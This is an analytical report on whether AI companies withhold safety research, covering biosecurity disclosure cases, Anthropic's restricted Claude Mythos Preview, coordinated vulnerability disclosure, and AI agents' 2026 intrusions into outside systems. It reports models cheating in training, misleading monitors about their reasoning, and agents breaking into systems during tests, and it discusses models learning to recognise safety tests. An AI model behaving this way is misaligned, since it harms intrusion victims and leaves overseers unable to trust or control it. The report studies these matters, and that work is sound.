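Some AI safety researchers suspect that companies withhold even pure safety research for commercial reasons, a practice they call safety hoarding. If they are right, a company with a rule like Anthropic's could leave much useful work unpublished without formally violating the rule.

The argument assumes that companies have safety results they do not publish, and there is good evidence for this. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former policy researcher at OpenAI described a growing number of approvals and said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper that found Gemini less safe than its rivals.

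In late 2023 a prominent Anthropic researcher described a policy of publishing safety research even if it hurt the company commercially, though the company still kept some work internal. In 2025 a senior colleague said that researchers were generally very free to publish. Both spoke anonymously, and neither said how many results the company had kept internal or why.

The argument also assumes that companies can profit from keeping safety research to themselves. Business customers want reliable models, so a better way to prevent failures is a selling point. A company might also delay publishing a result until the public cares more about the subject, or keep a safety technique secret so that regulators do not require something similar of every company.

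Self-driving cars provide the closest parallel. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that the companies that make them are reluctant to share crash data because they treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But car buyers care a great deal about whether they will be in a crash. A business that buys an AI model would bear only a tiny share of the harm from any catastrophe, so research on preventing catastrophes may be a much weaker selling point than research on everyday errors.

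Sometimes the same research serves both safety and capabilities. For example, an agent that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks wastes the customer's money now and may be a sign of more dangerous behaviour later. Companies would most plausibly hoard findings of this sort, because purely theoretical work on distant dangers gives them little to sell.

The last premise is that withholding research does harm. Researchers at several companies may spend months solving a problem that a competitor has already solved, and a rival may release a stronger model without a safeguard it would have copied. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading developers share safety information, could reduce these harms. Its members have an information-sharing agreement, but its full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what it requires or how it is enforced.

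Defenders of the companies reply that writing a paper takes time. A team that has fixed a problem may prefer to start on the next one, especially if the result is minor. Even people who worry about hoarding expect such ordinary reasons to explain most unpublished safety work. This argument is weaker for important results, and it does not explain why a company would block publication of a finished paper.

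Other safety research produces results that are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing such a method before anyone has a fix mainly helps attackers. This may justify withholding the details from the public, but the company could often share them privately with other developers.

A less common argument against publishing is that it contaminates training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, including papers about how AI misbehaves and how researchers catch it. A future model might imitate the misbehaviour or learn to recognise the tests. Alex Turner, who later resigned from DeepMind, has drawn attention to this risk. But he doubts that pessimists about AI would make much difference by censoring themselves, because the data contains trillions of other words. A company worried about this could keep its test questions secret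 and still publish its conclusions.

The evidence supports the claim that companies withhold safety research, and that DeepMind sometimes does so for business reasons. It does not show that hoarding is common, and the known accounts suggest that it is uncommon at Anthropic.

### Counting safety papers by topic

If companies withhold commercially awkward research, some topics should be missing from their publications. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, looked for such gaps in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). It sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to safety. It found few or no papers on the safety of many AI systems acting together, on systems designed to be safe from the start, or on deliberately misaligned test models like those in *Sleeper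 Agents*.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that companies increasingly focused on alignment and pre-release testing. They published little about some problems that appear once people use the products, such as misinformation, addictive features and copyright. Research on these topics could embarrass a company or help someone sue it.

Neither count can show hoarding, because a missing paper may mean that nobody did the research. The Institute tried to address this by asking which topics companies had reason to study, whether or not they published. Outsiders could also compare the number of safety papers with the share of computing power Anthropic uses for safety. If that share rose for several years while the number of papers fell, they would have reason to ask whether Anthropic was withholding results. Anthropic's figure covers only one week, and both paper counts stop before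 2026, so outsiders cannot yet make this comparison.

### Predictions 3 and 4

Prediction 3 is that hybrids apply different rules to different units or kinds of research. Anthropic's policy matches this almost exactly and resembles selective coupling. The policy's categories also seem to affect what the company publishes, since it releases detailed studies of deception but says little about how it makes training more efficient.

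Profit-seeking would also explain these separate rules, so the most informative cases are those where Anthropic published something valuable to rivals. Constitutional AI comes closest, because rivals could copy it and save money. But Anthropic published it before Claude was on general sale, when it had few customers to lose. If Anthropic published an equally valuable method in 2026, with almost $900 billion in commitments to meet, that would be much better evidence against the profit explanation.

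Safety and capabilities research also overlap, as the eight university centres would suggest. METR's assessment was safety research, but its evidence described capabilities, so Anthropic applied both rules to it.

Prediction 4, that policy and practice diverge where outsiders cannot check, is usually impossible to test because outsiders see only one version of events. METR, however, saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Its central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

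The public sentence was defensible but conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had. The difference matters because the company had set an early-warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

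This gives prediction 4 modest support. Anthropic published a report, keeping a promise that anyone could check, but was less exact about something readers could not check. However, it did not break a formal rule, and it gave METR the document that exposed the gap. The gap also does not look like advertising, since a company preparing to sell shares might have preferred the larger number. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic follows the publication policy itself, because they have no list of its finished safety research to compare with what it has published.

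## Two company papers on AI-designed toxic substances

When Anthropic keeps a training method secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it fears misuse or competition. Motives are easier to judge in two cases where companies found something dangerous that they did not sell. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery firm, reported in 2022 that its software could propose poisons. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners reported that AI-redesigned proteins could pass the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Both companies published a warning and withheld the most hazardous material.

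### The drug-discovery paper

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a conference talk on how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. To prepare, the firm's scientists reversed their software's goal so that it looked for toxic molecules. It proposed about 40,000 in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

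The scientists described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Two of the four authors worked outside the firm, one at Spiez Laboratory and one at King's College London, so the firm had advice from weapons specialists before it published. The firm does not appear to have delayed the paper deliberately, and a delay would have achieved little because nobody was working on a fix.

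The paper left out the molecules' structures, and the team did not make any of the molecules in a laboratory. David Relman, a Stanford researcher, told WBHM that the team thought the structures were "way too dangerous" to publish and meant the paper as a warning. Publishing the warning without the structures was sensible by Shevlane and Dafoe's test, since the warning does not depend on them.

One objection to the paper is that it advertised the idea of using AI to design poisons. OpenAI believed that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted people to discuss misusing it, and a paper about poisons could do the same. A company that withholds a list of molecules can release it later if the danger passes, but it cannot undo telling readers that the experiment worked. However, people skilled enough to run such software could probably have thought of the idea themselves, and anyone who needed the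 paper to suggest it would still have to make the chemicals. Nobody has measured how many people the paper alerted, either among those who might misuse the idea or among those who might guard against it.

### Microsoft's confidential period

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete case for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that it would get past the software that custom DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of one toxin on a computer. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran them through their software, and nearly all passed.

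The two Microsoft researchers wrote an internal report dated 27 October 2023, which is listed on the project's website, *The Paraphrase Project*. According to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, White House biosecurity adviser Greg McKelvey came to the workshop with the paper in hand and told them they probably should not distribute it. Horvitz then consulted Microsoft's head of security and followed the computer-security practice of keeping a flaw confidential until a fix is ready.

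| Date | Who learned of the finding | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Two suppliers, a few officials and other trusted contacts | The test sequences or the internal report |
| About July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members | The vulnerability, details of the fixes and where to get updated software |
| December 2024 | The public | A preprint with much of the data missing |
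| 2 October 2025 | The public | A paper in *Science*, with more data; vetted researchers could apply for the rest |

The public therefore waited about 14 months to learn of the problem and 23 months for the full paper. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that suppliers had a patch for all the major screening systems within one or two weeks, and that the team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to publish and how.

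The early patch dealt with only one toxin. To see whether the fixes worked more widely, the team tested 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them subject to export controls or similar rules, and ten viral proteins. This extended the confidential work with partners to about ten months, and the delay had a clear protective purpose. After the suppliers had the improved software, further delay protected people only if the paper itself would have helped an attacker, and the experts disagreed about whether it would.

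Horvitz's team put the question to government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy specialists. Some thought researchers should never share such information, because an engineered disease could kill so many people. Others thought nobody could build defences without it. Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening programs at the defence contractor RTX, wanted to know whom the team could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they decided to include anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, since that person was already close enough to the problem.

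The team applied similar reasoning to the contents of the paper. Co-author Tessa Alexanian said they asked whether publishing each piece of data would change the risk, given that the AI tools were already free. As a result, they published more than they were first inclined to, and she noted that the final paper includes a lot of information missing from the preprint.

### What *Science* demanded

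*Science* rejected the first submission because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce, according to The Tech. Horvitz was not surprised, since he had withheld sensitive details to prevent criminals from reproducing the work. The reviewers asked for some of those details, even though the manuscript explained why they were missing.

*Science* accepted the authors' proposal that a committee decide who could see the withheld material. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before, as far as the company knew. Four years earlier, Partnership on AI had listed sharing code only with vetted people as an option for risky papers. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, was one of three people who opened an April 2025 workshop on publishing computational biology, according to the agenda in the National Academies'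 *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Participants suggested tiered oversight and assessing risks early in research.

Peer review made Microsoft disclose more than it had first chosen to. Nobody could make OpenAI do the same in 2023, when it published its GPT-4 report itself and left out the model's size.

### How researchers get the withheld material

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code and runs the access scheme. It sorts the material into three tiers. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds whether the screening software flagged each one, and the third contains the code needed to repeat the study. The authors thought each successive tier would be more useful to someone who wanted to do harm.

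Applicants state who they are, their affiliation and what they intend to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS, said that anyone with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should usually get it. Applicants without an institution can explain why they have none. If the committee refuses a request, it gives its reasons and the applicant can reply. She modelled the process on how DNA suppliers check their customers.

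On Navaie's disclosure ladder, this would be level L2, controlled access, with the delay from L3. The IBBIS rules also provide for releasing material once the risk subsides. If Horvitz is right that his project was the first to manage a hazardous publication this way, the 2022 paper had no similar arrangement. A chemist who wanted to check the 40,000 molecules would presumably have had to persuade the company itself to share them.

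The main weakness of the scheme is that it depends on one custodian. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run it permanently and arranged for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes, but the committee could still judge requests poorly. If it is too strict, legitimate researchers cannot test the paper's claims, and if it is too lax, the precautions achieve little. IBBIS is also not fully independent of the work, since Alexanian co-wrote the paper and Microsoft paid for the scheme. A researcher who suspected a mistake in the study would have to apply to an organisation with a stake in it. It would help outsiders judge whether the process is fair if IBBIS regularly published how many requests it receives and refuses.

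Others may copy this approach. Alexanian said IBBIS was already talking to researchers with similar data. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes managed access to the tools themselves. That would be a bigger change, because scientists use the tools every day, while few people need the withheld parts of one paper.

### How well the fix worked

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that some of the tools they tested could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. Wittmann said that the results varied widely and that some tools flagged hardly any of the most worrying sequences. After the fixes, the tools detected 97 per cent on average, but there is no single detection rate from before the fixes to compare with this.

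That average covers only the versions that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original protein. Out of 1,000 such versions, the average tool would miss about 30. If the predictions were poor, the team may also have concentrated on the wrong versions.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same group later gave four of the improved tools a harder test. Two passed robustly without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. The group still called for new kinds of screening as AI improves. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who also worked on the *Science* paper, wanted someone to repeat the original study every six months because the AI tools it used were already two years old. Each repeat could produce another hazardous result, and the researchers would again have to decide what to publish. Wittmann hopes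 they can reuse the access scheme rather than spend another year and a half designing one.

### Whether the designs would cause harm

Neither team made any of its designs, so nobody knows how many would be toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory tests would be an important reality check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out that producing a working toxin from a computer design takes expertise, equipment, time and money. He added that many of the proteins might be impractical to make, as the researchers acknowledge, but he still thought the risk was serious.

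Few people may also be attempting such attacks. Diggans said that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of would-be attackers may be close to zero. He speaks for a company that wants customers and governments to trust it, and a count of referrals leaves out anyone the software did not flag. But if he is right, both the danger of publishing and the value of the warning are smaller than they first appear.

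The uncertainty matters less for the paper on redesigned proteins, because suppliers could install better software whether or not any of the proteins would have worked, and would lose little if the threat turned out to be imaginary. The 2022 paper offered no similar fix, so its value depends more on whether drug designers became more careful after reading it.

### Why the companies published

Publishing gave rivals little advantage over either company. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was looking for medicines and had no use for poisons, and Microsoft's team had used free tools. The loss to rivals, C in the earlier formula, was therefore close to zero, while an article in a leading journal improved each company's reputation and made it more attractive to scientists. A company that cared only about profit would probably have published too. It might also have left out the dangerous details, since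 the articles earned most of the credit without them.

This explains Microsoft's long delay less well. By late 2023 it had an alarming result and a first fix, and a blog post would have brought it attention at once. By waiting, it risked another group publishing first, and it spent staff time and an endowment on the access scheme. The risk and expense suggest that safety did influence the decision, but they were small for a company of Microsoft's size, and in return it got a paper in *Science*, which carries more prestige than a blog post.

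Microsoft also had an interest in how governments interpreted the finding. Wittmann said that providing a solution helps avoid "a knee-jerk reaction" against AI tools for biology, and he wants safeguards to focus less on the models than on the wider system around them. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) likewise calls DNA screening a critical control point and advocates better biosecurity without slower innovation. The technical case for this is good, because the same model can design a medicine or a toxin, and neither exists until someone makes it. But rules for DNA suppliers would also burden an AI developer less than limits on its models.

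Several of the paper's other authors worked for DNA suppliers or makers of screening software. These companies had their own reasons to publish once the fix was ready, including showing customers that they had dealt with the problem before anyone was known to have exploited it.

Horvitz's seniority probably mattered as well. He led the project and was also one of Microsoft's top executives, so he could approach suppliers' chief executives and find money for a permanent archive. A junior researcher with the same result would have had to persuade a senior executive to do these things.

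### Predictions 1 and 2

Growing competition, the cause in prediction 1, does not explain what either company withheld, because the material was dangerous but had little value to rivals. The makers of the screening tools shared their fixes through a consortium whose members compete for the same customers. This is only slight evidence against the prediction, because those members had a common interest in avoiding a disaster that would discredit them all, and neither paper contained a commercial secret that its publisher needed to protect.

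Microsoft never published a report on Bing Chat's strange behaviour in February 2023, yet eight months later it began the protein study, which led to a detailed public account of a flaw in other companies' software. Profit-seeking would explain the difference, since only a report on Bing Chat would have embarrassed Microsoft, but different people handled the two cases, and the protein study was a research project from the start.

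Both companies cited safety as their reason for withholding material, and neither had an obvious commercial reason to keep it secret. This is mild evidence against prediction 2, that the two reasons usually coincide. However, neither company had to give up sales to withhold the material. The cases suggest that a company may withhold something for safety alone when it loses little by doing so, but they don't show what either company would have done if its customers had wanted to buy the dangerous result.

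## Claude Mythos Preview: results published, model withheld

The companies gave up little by withholding the poison designs and the redesigned toxins, which nobody wanted to buy, but many businesses would have paid for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it would not put it on general sale. It was the most capable model Anthropic had built and was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this skill was the main reason for withholding the model.

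### What Anthropic released

The system card runs to about 240 pages and covers, among other things, whether the model could help with weapons, evade safeguards or automate AI research. A separate report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes the model's work on software flaws. The model itself went to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, on terms that allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity.

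Anthropic therefore published the finding, much of the evidence and an outline of its tests, but restricted access to the model. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, but two students could rebuild that model for about $50,000. A rival company was the most likely source of a model comparable to Mythos. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and also planned to offer it to only a few companies.

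Anthropic says in a footnote to the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. This was its first system card for a model it did not make generally available. Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic admits in the card that this internal use exposed problems in its safety processes.

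### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Anthropic handled the flaws themselves through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a computer-security practice in which the finder privately tells whoever maintains the software and publishes the details once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. Without a deadline, a maintainer could ignore the report indefinitely. Finders often wait a while after the fix as well, because attackers can learn from it where the flaw was and many users are slow to install it.

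In 2026, Anthropic gave maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw and generally waited 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens these periods for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Maintainers will have 30 days for the two most serious grades of flaw and 45 for the rest, and the wait after a fix will drop to 30 days. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days. OpenAI sets no deadline by default.

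Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they are struggling to keep up with reports of flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight, though some of the reports were recent. With a 30-day deadline, Anthropic may publish more flaws that attackers can still use. Longer deadlines are risky too, because someone else with a similar model may find the same flaw during the wait.

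Checking the findings also takes time. By the same count, Claude models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic hired the firms to avoid overwhelming maintainers with false alarms. At the launch in April, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, so Anthropic could describe hardly any of them.

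### Commitments to unpublished flaws

Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so their report included cryptographic commitments to flaws and exploits they could not yet describe. Each commitment is a hash, a short code that a public formula computes from a document. Nobody can feasibly write a different document that gives the same code. Partnership on AI had suggested using hashes to protect researchers' credit during a delay.

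When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can run the formula on it and compare the result with the earlier hash. If the two match, Anthropic had the document when it published the hash. Anthropic used the hashes so that outsiders could eventually hold it to its claims.

A hash does not show the quality of a document, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could even be empty. A matching hash also does not prove that the model found the flaw without human help. By mid-July Anthropic had not replaced any of the hashes in the April report with documents, though it had allowed itself up to 135 days after reporting each flaw to a maintainer.

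Anthropic also set up a public ledger, which contained 7,349 entries by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a hash stays in the ledger even if Anthropic withdraws the finding behind it. The company therefore cannot commit to many doubtful findings and quietly delete the wrong ones, although outsiders may never learn what a withdrawn entry contained. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so a careful reader would check them against an archived copy of the ledger.

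In June, Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, made an early outside check in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Nearly three weeks after the ledger opened, it still showed only 27 fixed flaws, and ten undisclosed flaws had passed the 90-day deadline. It also omitted a flaw that Anthropic had named in its April announcement. Garrity found that several fixes predated Anthropic's report to the maintainer, so someone else may have found those flaws first.

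By November the dashboard listed the missing flaw and more than 90 other entries from the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Anthropic had also reduced three of its totals after discovering that it had counted many findings twice.

### The British government's tests

The best independent evidence about the model is in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute, a British government body, first tested the model on puzzles that required breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

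The institute also built a simulated corporate network, much like the practice network in the earlier hacking test. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

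The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because the testers gave the model access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. However, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a determined attacker with more money might do better.

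In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network in 3 of 10, matching the first version of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on this test was brief.

The table compares what outsiders could check with what they could not.

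| Claim | What outsiders could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview can attack a network on its own | The AI Security Institute's results on simulated networks | Its success against well-defended networks |
| It found thousands of serious flaws | Fixed flaws in public records; others later, with the hashes | Flaws Anthropic had not yet published, and how serious they were |
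| It writes exploits far better than Opus 4.6 | The institute's comparison of the two models on related tasks | Anthropic's own count of 181 successes against 2 in a test on the Firefox browser |
| Glasswing partners found over 10,000 serious flaws by June | Any flaws the partners chose to publish | The total |

Carlini and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that their Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal protections.

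### Whether the warning was an advertisement

The terms of Project Glasswing encouraged the suspicion that Anthropic's warning about the model's dangerous capability was also an advertisement for it. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of usage, then charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus. The programme worked partly as a free trial for important customers, who would have a reason to keep paying once their security teams relied on the model.

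Anthropic also had a commercial reason to delay a general release. In March 2026, a misconfigured website system exposed nearly 3,000 of its internal files. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes leaked drafts of the announcement, in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. Anthropic also warned in the drafts of attacks that would outpace defenders, so both the commercial and security reasons for delay were present before the launch. But because Anthropic wrote the drafts for publication, they are weak evidence of what its managers said in private.

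*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, criticized Anthropic for claiming thousands of flaws in its launch posts but giving no count in the system card. This was a fair reason for doubt at the time. By November, security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, which removes much of that doubt, although the total covers several Claude models and Anthropic chose the firms.

Defenders of the company could also point out that competitors took part. Google and Microsoft offered the model to participants through their cloud services, but they could earn money from this, so their involvement is only slight evidence that they believed the warning. The flaws that the first partners found are much better evidence that the danger was real, although a true warning can also be good advertising. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June these partners had found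 more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

The security expert Bruce Schneier raised a different objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He saw withholding the model as a sign of seriousness, but disliked that a private company was deciding which critical systems to defend first. Fifty companies, he argued, cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. At first, the companies could not share their findings outside the programme. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic changed this in May, so that partners could tell regulators, maintainers or the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

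### How long Anthropic withheld the model class

Anthropic released two successors on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted defenders. The release came nine weeks after the announcement and 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. Dario Amodei later mentioned four months, which is closer to the 15 weeks.

Three days after the release, the US government used export controls to withdraw Mythos 5 worldwide, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy. The controls also covered Fable 5. The newsletter reported that the government lifted them on 30 June but warned that it could reimpose them.

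Anthropic said in April that it wanted safeguards in place to block the most dangerous outputs before it released such models widely. The delay gave it time to build them, but was too short for maintainers to repair most of the software. Five months after the June release, most of the reported flaws still had no fix. Withholding the model also protected people less once rivals had similar ones. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* relays sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This suggests that an earlier release might have passed without disaster, though GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards and defenders had already had some warning.

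### Publishing what hidden models produce

Anthropic continued to publish Mythos Preview's results without releasing the model. In July Anthropic described weaknesses it had found in two cryptographic algorithms. The weaknesses did not affect any system in use. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

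On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs, but no readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports him saying that a machine-written draft exceeded 250,000 pages and that he did not yet fully understand some of Claude's steps.

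A computer can confirm that a Lean proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people must check that the statement is the right one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library ran several independent checking programs and certified both the statement and the proof as correct within a day. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that other teams have since checked the proof, and that one cut it to about 76,000 lines.

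The proof is therefore very probably correct, but mathematicians still lack a version they can read and learn from. It also has not won the $1 million prize for solving the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

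Outsiders could verify the proof without using the model or trusting Anthropic, which they could not do with most of the software flaws in April. But the proof does not show how much Alpöge guided Claude, how often Claude failed or what the work cost, and outsiders would need to know this to judge how capable the model is.

Publishing such results has little commercial downside, because a proof brings prestige without showing rivals how to train the model. Alpöge found the proof on 15 November and asked Amodei whether he could announce it. Alpöge announced it the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He wrote that there was "a constraint to respect", called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it. Announcing the proof before the share sale would have done more to raise the offer price, so the timing is poor evidence of a publicity plan.

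A harmless result can still reveal a dangerous ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a huge quantity of enriched uranium. The article also raises the possibility that the model's talent does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

### Staff who want models kept internal

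Four days after the Riemann announcement, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Its reporters drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the employees' concerns that some models cheat to score well in training and that the most advanced give their human monitors misleading accounts of their reasoning.

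Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want future models kept for internal use, and others want their companies to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle option, which would let customers use such models only for certain business, scientific and mathematical work. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) notes that neither company had formally decided to stop releasing or developing models. The sources were anonymous, so it is unclear how many employees hold each view.

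OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Anthropic's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a good objection, since a model that deceives its monitors could do damage inside the company. Outsiders would also depend more on what the company chose to publish about an internal model. Anthropic wrote a system card for Mythos Preview, but a company could easily skip one for a model it never sold.

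### Predictions 2 and 4

Prediction 2 is that companies cite safety as their reason for withholding mainly when they also have commercial reasons to withhold. Anthropic had some commercial reasons here, since Mythos Preview was expensive to run and limited access made it look exclusive. But Anthropic also turned away ordinary customers for nine weeks while its main rival was preparing a similar model. It probably lost sales, though nobody outside the company knows how many, or whether it had enough computing power to serve more customers. The case is therefore ambiguous. Withholding a model that was cheap to run would have been clearer evidence of restraint.

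Keeping the strongest models internal for years would be more expensive, and some employees reportedly doubt that their executives would put safety before profit. The company would still get some commercial benefit, because its researchers could use the models to build the next ones.

Prediction 4 is that policy and practice diverge where outsiders cannot check. The known gaps at Project Glasswing do not follow this pattern, because Anthropic's own publications revealed them. Garrity could spot the missed deadlines only because Anthropic had published a ledger. Under Anthropic's policy, a human researcher generally confirms each flaw before the company reports it. According to its dashboard, Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check, and some may be false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic's staff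 may have reviewed others. A shortage of reviewers explains these gaps at least as well as a policy meant for show.

Outsiders cannot see whether every partner kept to the cybersecurity-only terms or how Anthropic chose which flaws to review first. The intrusions by Anthropic's own models, which began in April and became public in July, are a better test of the prediction because the company could at first have kept them secret.

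## How four companies disclosed agents' intrusions in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests or training. Each company had accidentally discovered a dangerous capability and had to decide when to tell the victims and the public. Unlike a result in a company's own test network, an intrusion has a victim who may be unable to repair the damage without being told about it.

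| Case | Date of event | Company knew | Company told the victim or government | Public learned | Did outsiders examine the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI | Partly: METR and Redwood Research, 26 August |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September, from Australian officials | Partly: the agency confirmed the flaw |
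| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July; it was still trying to reach one on 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | METR review planned; outcome unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August, from Meta | Unknown |
| Google and three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, from the press; Google then confirmed it | Unknown |

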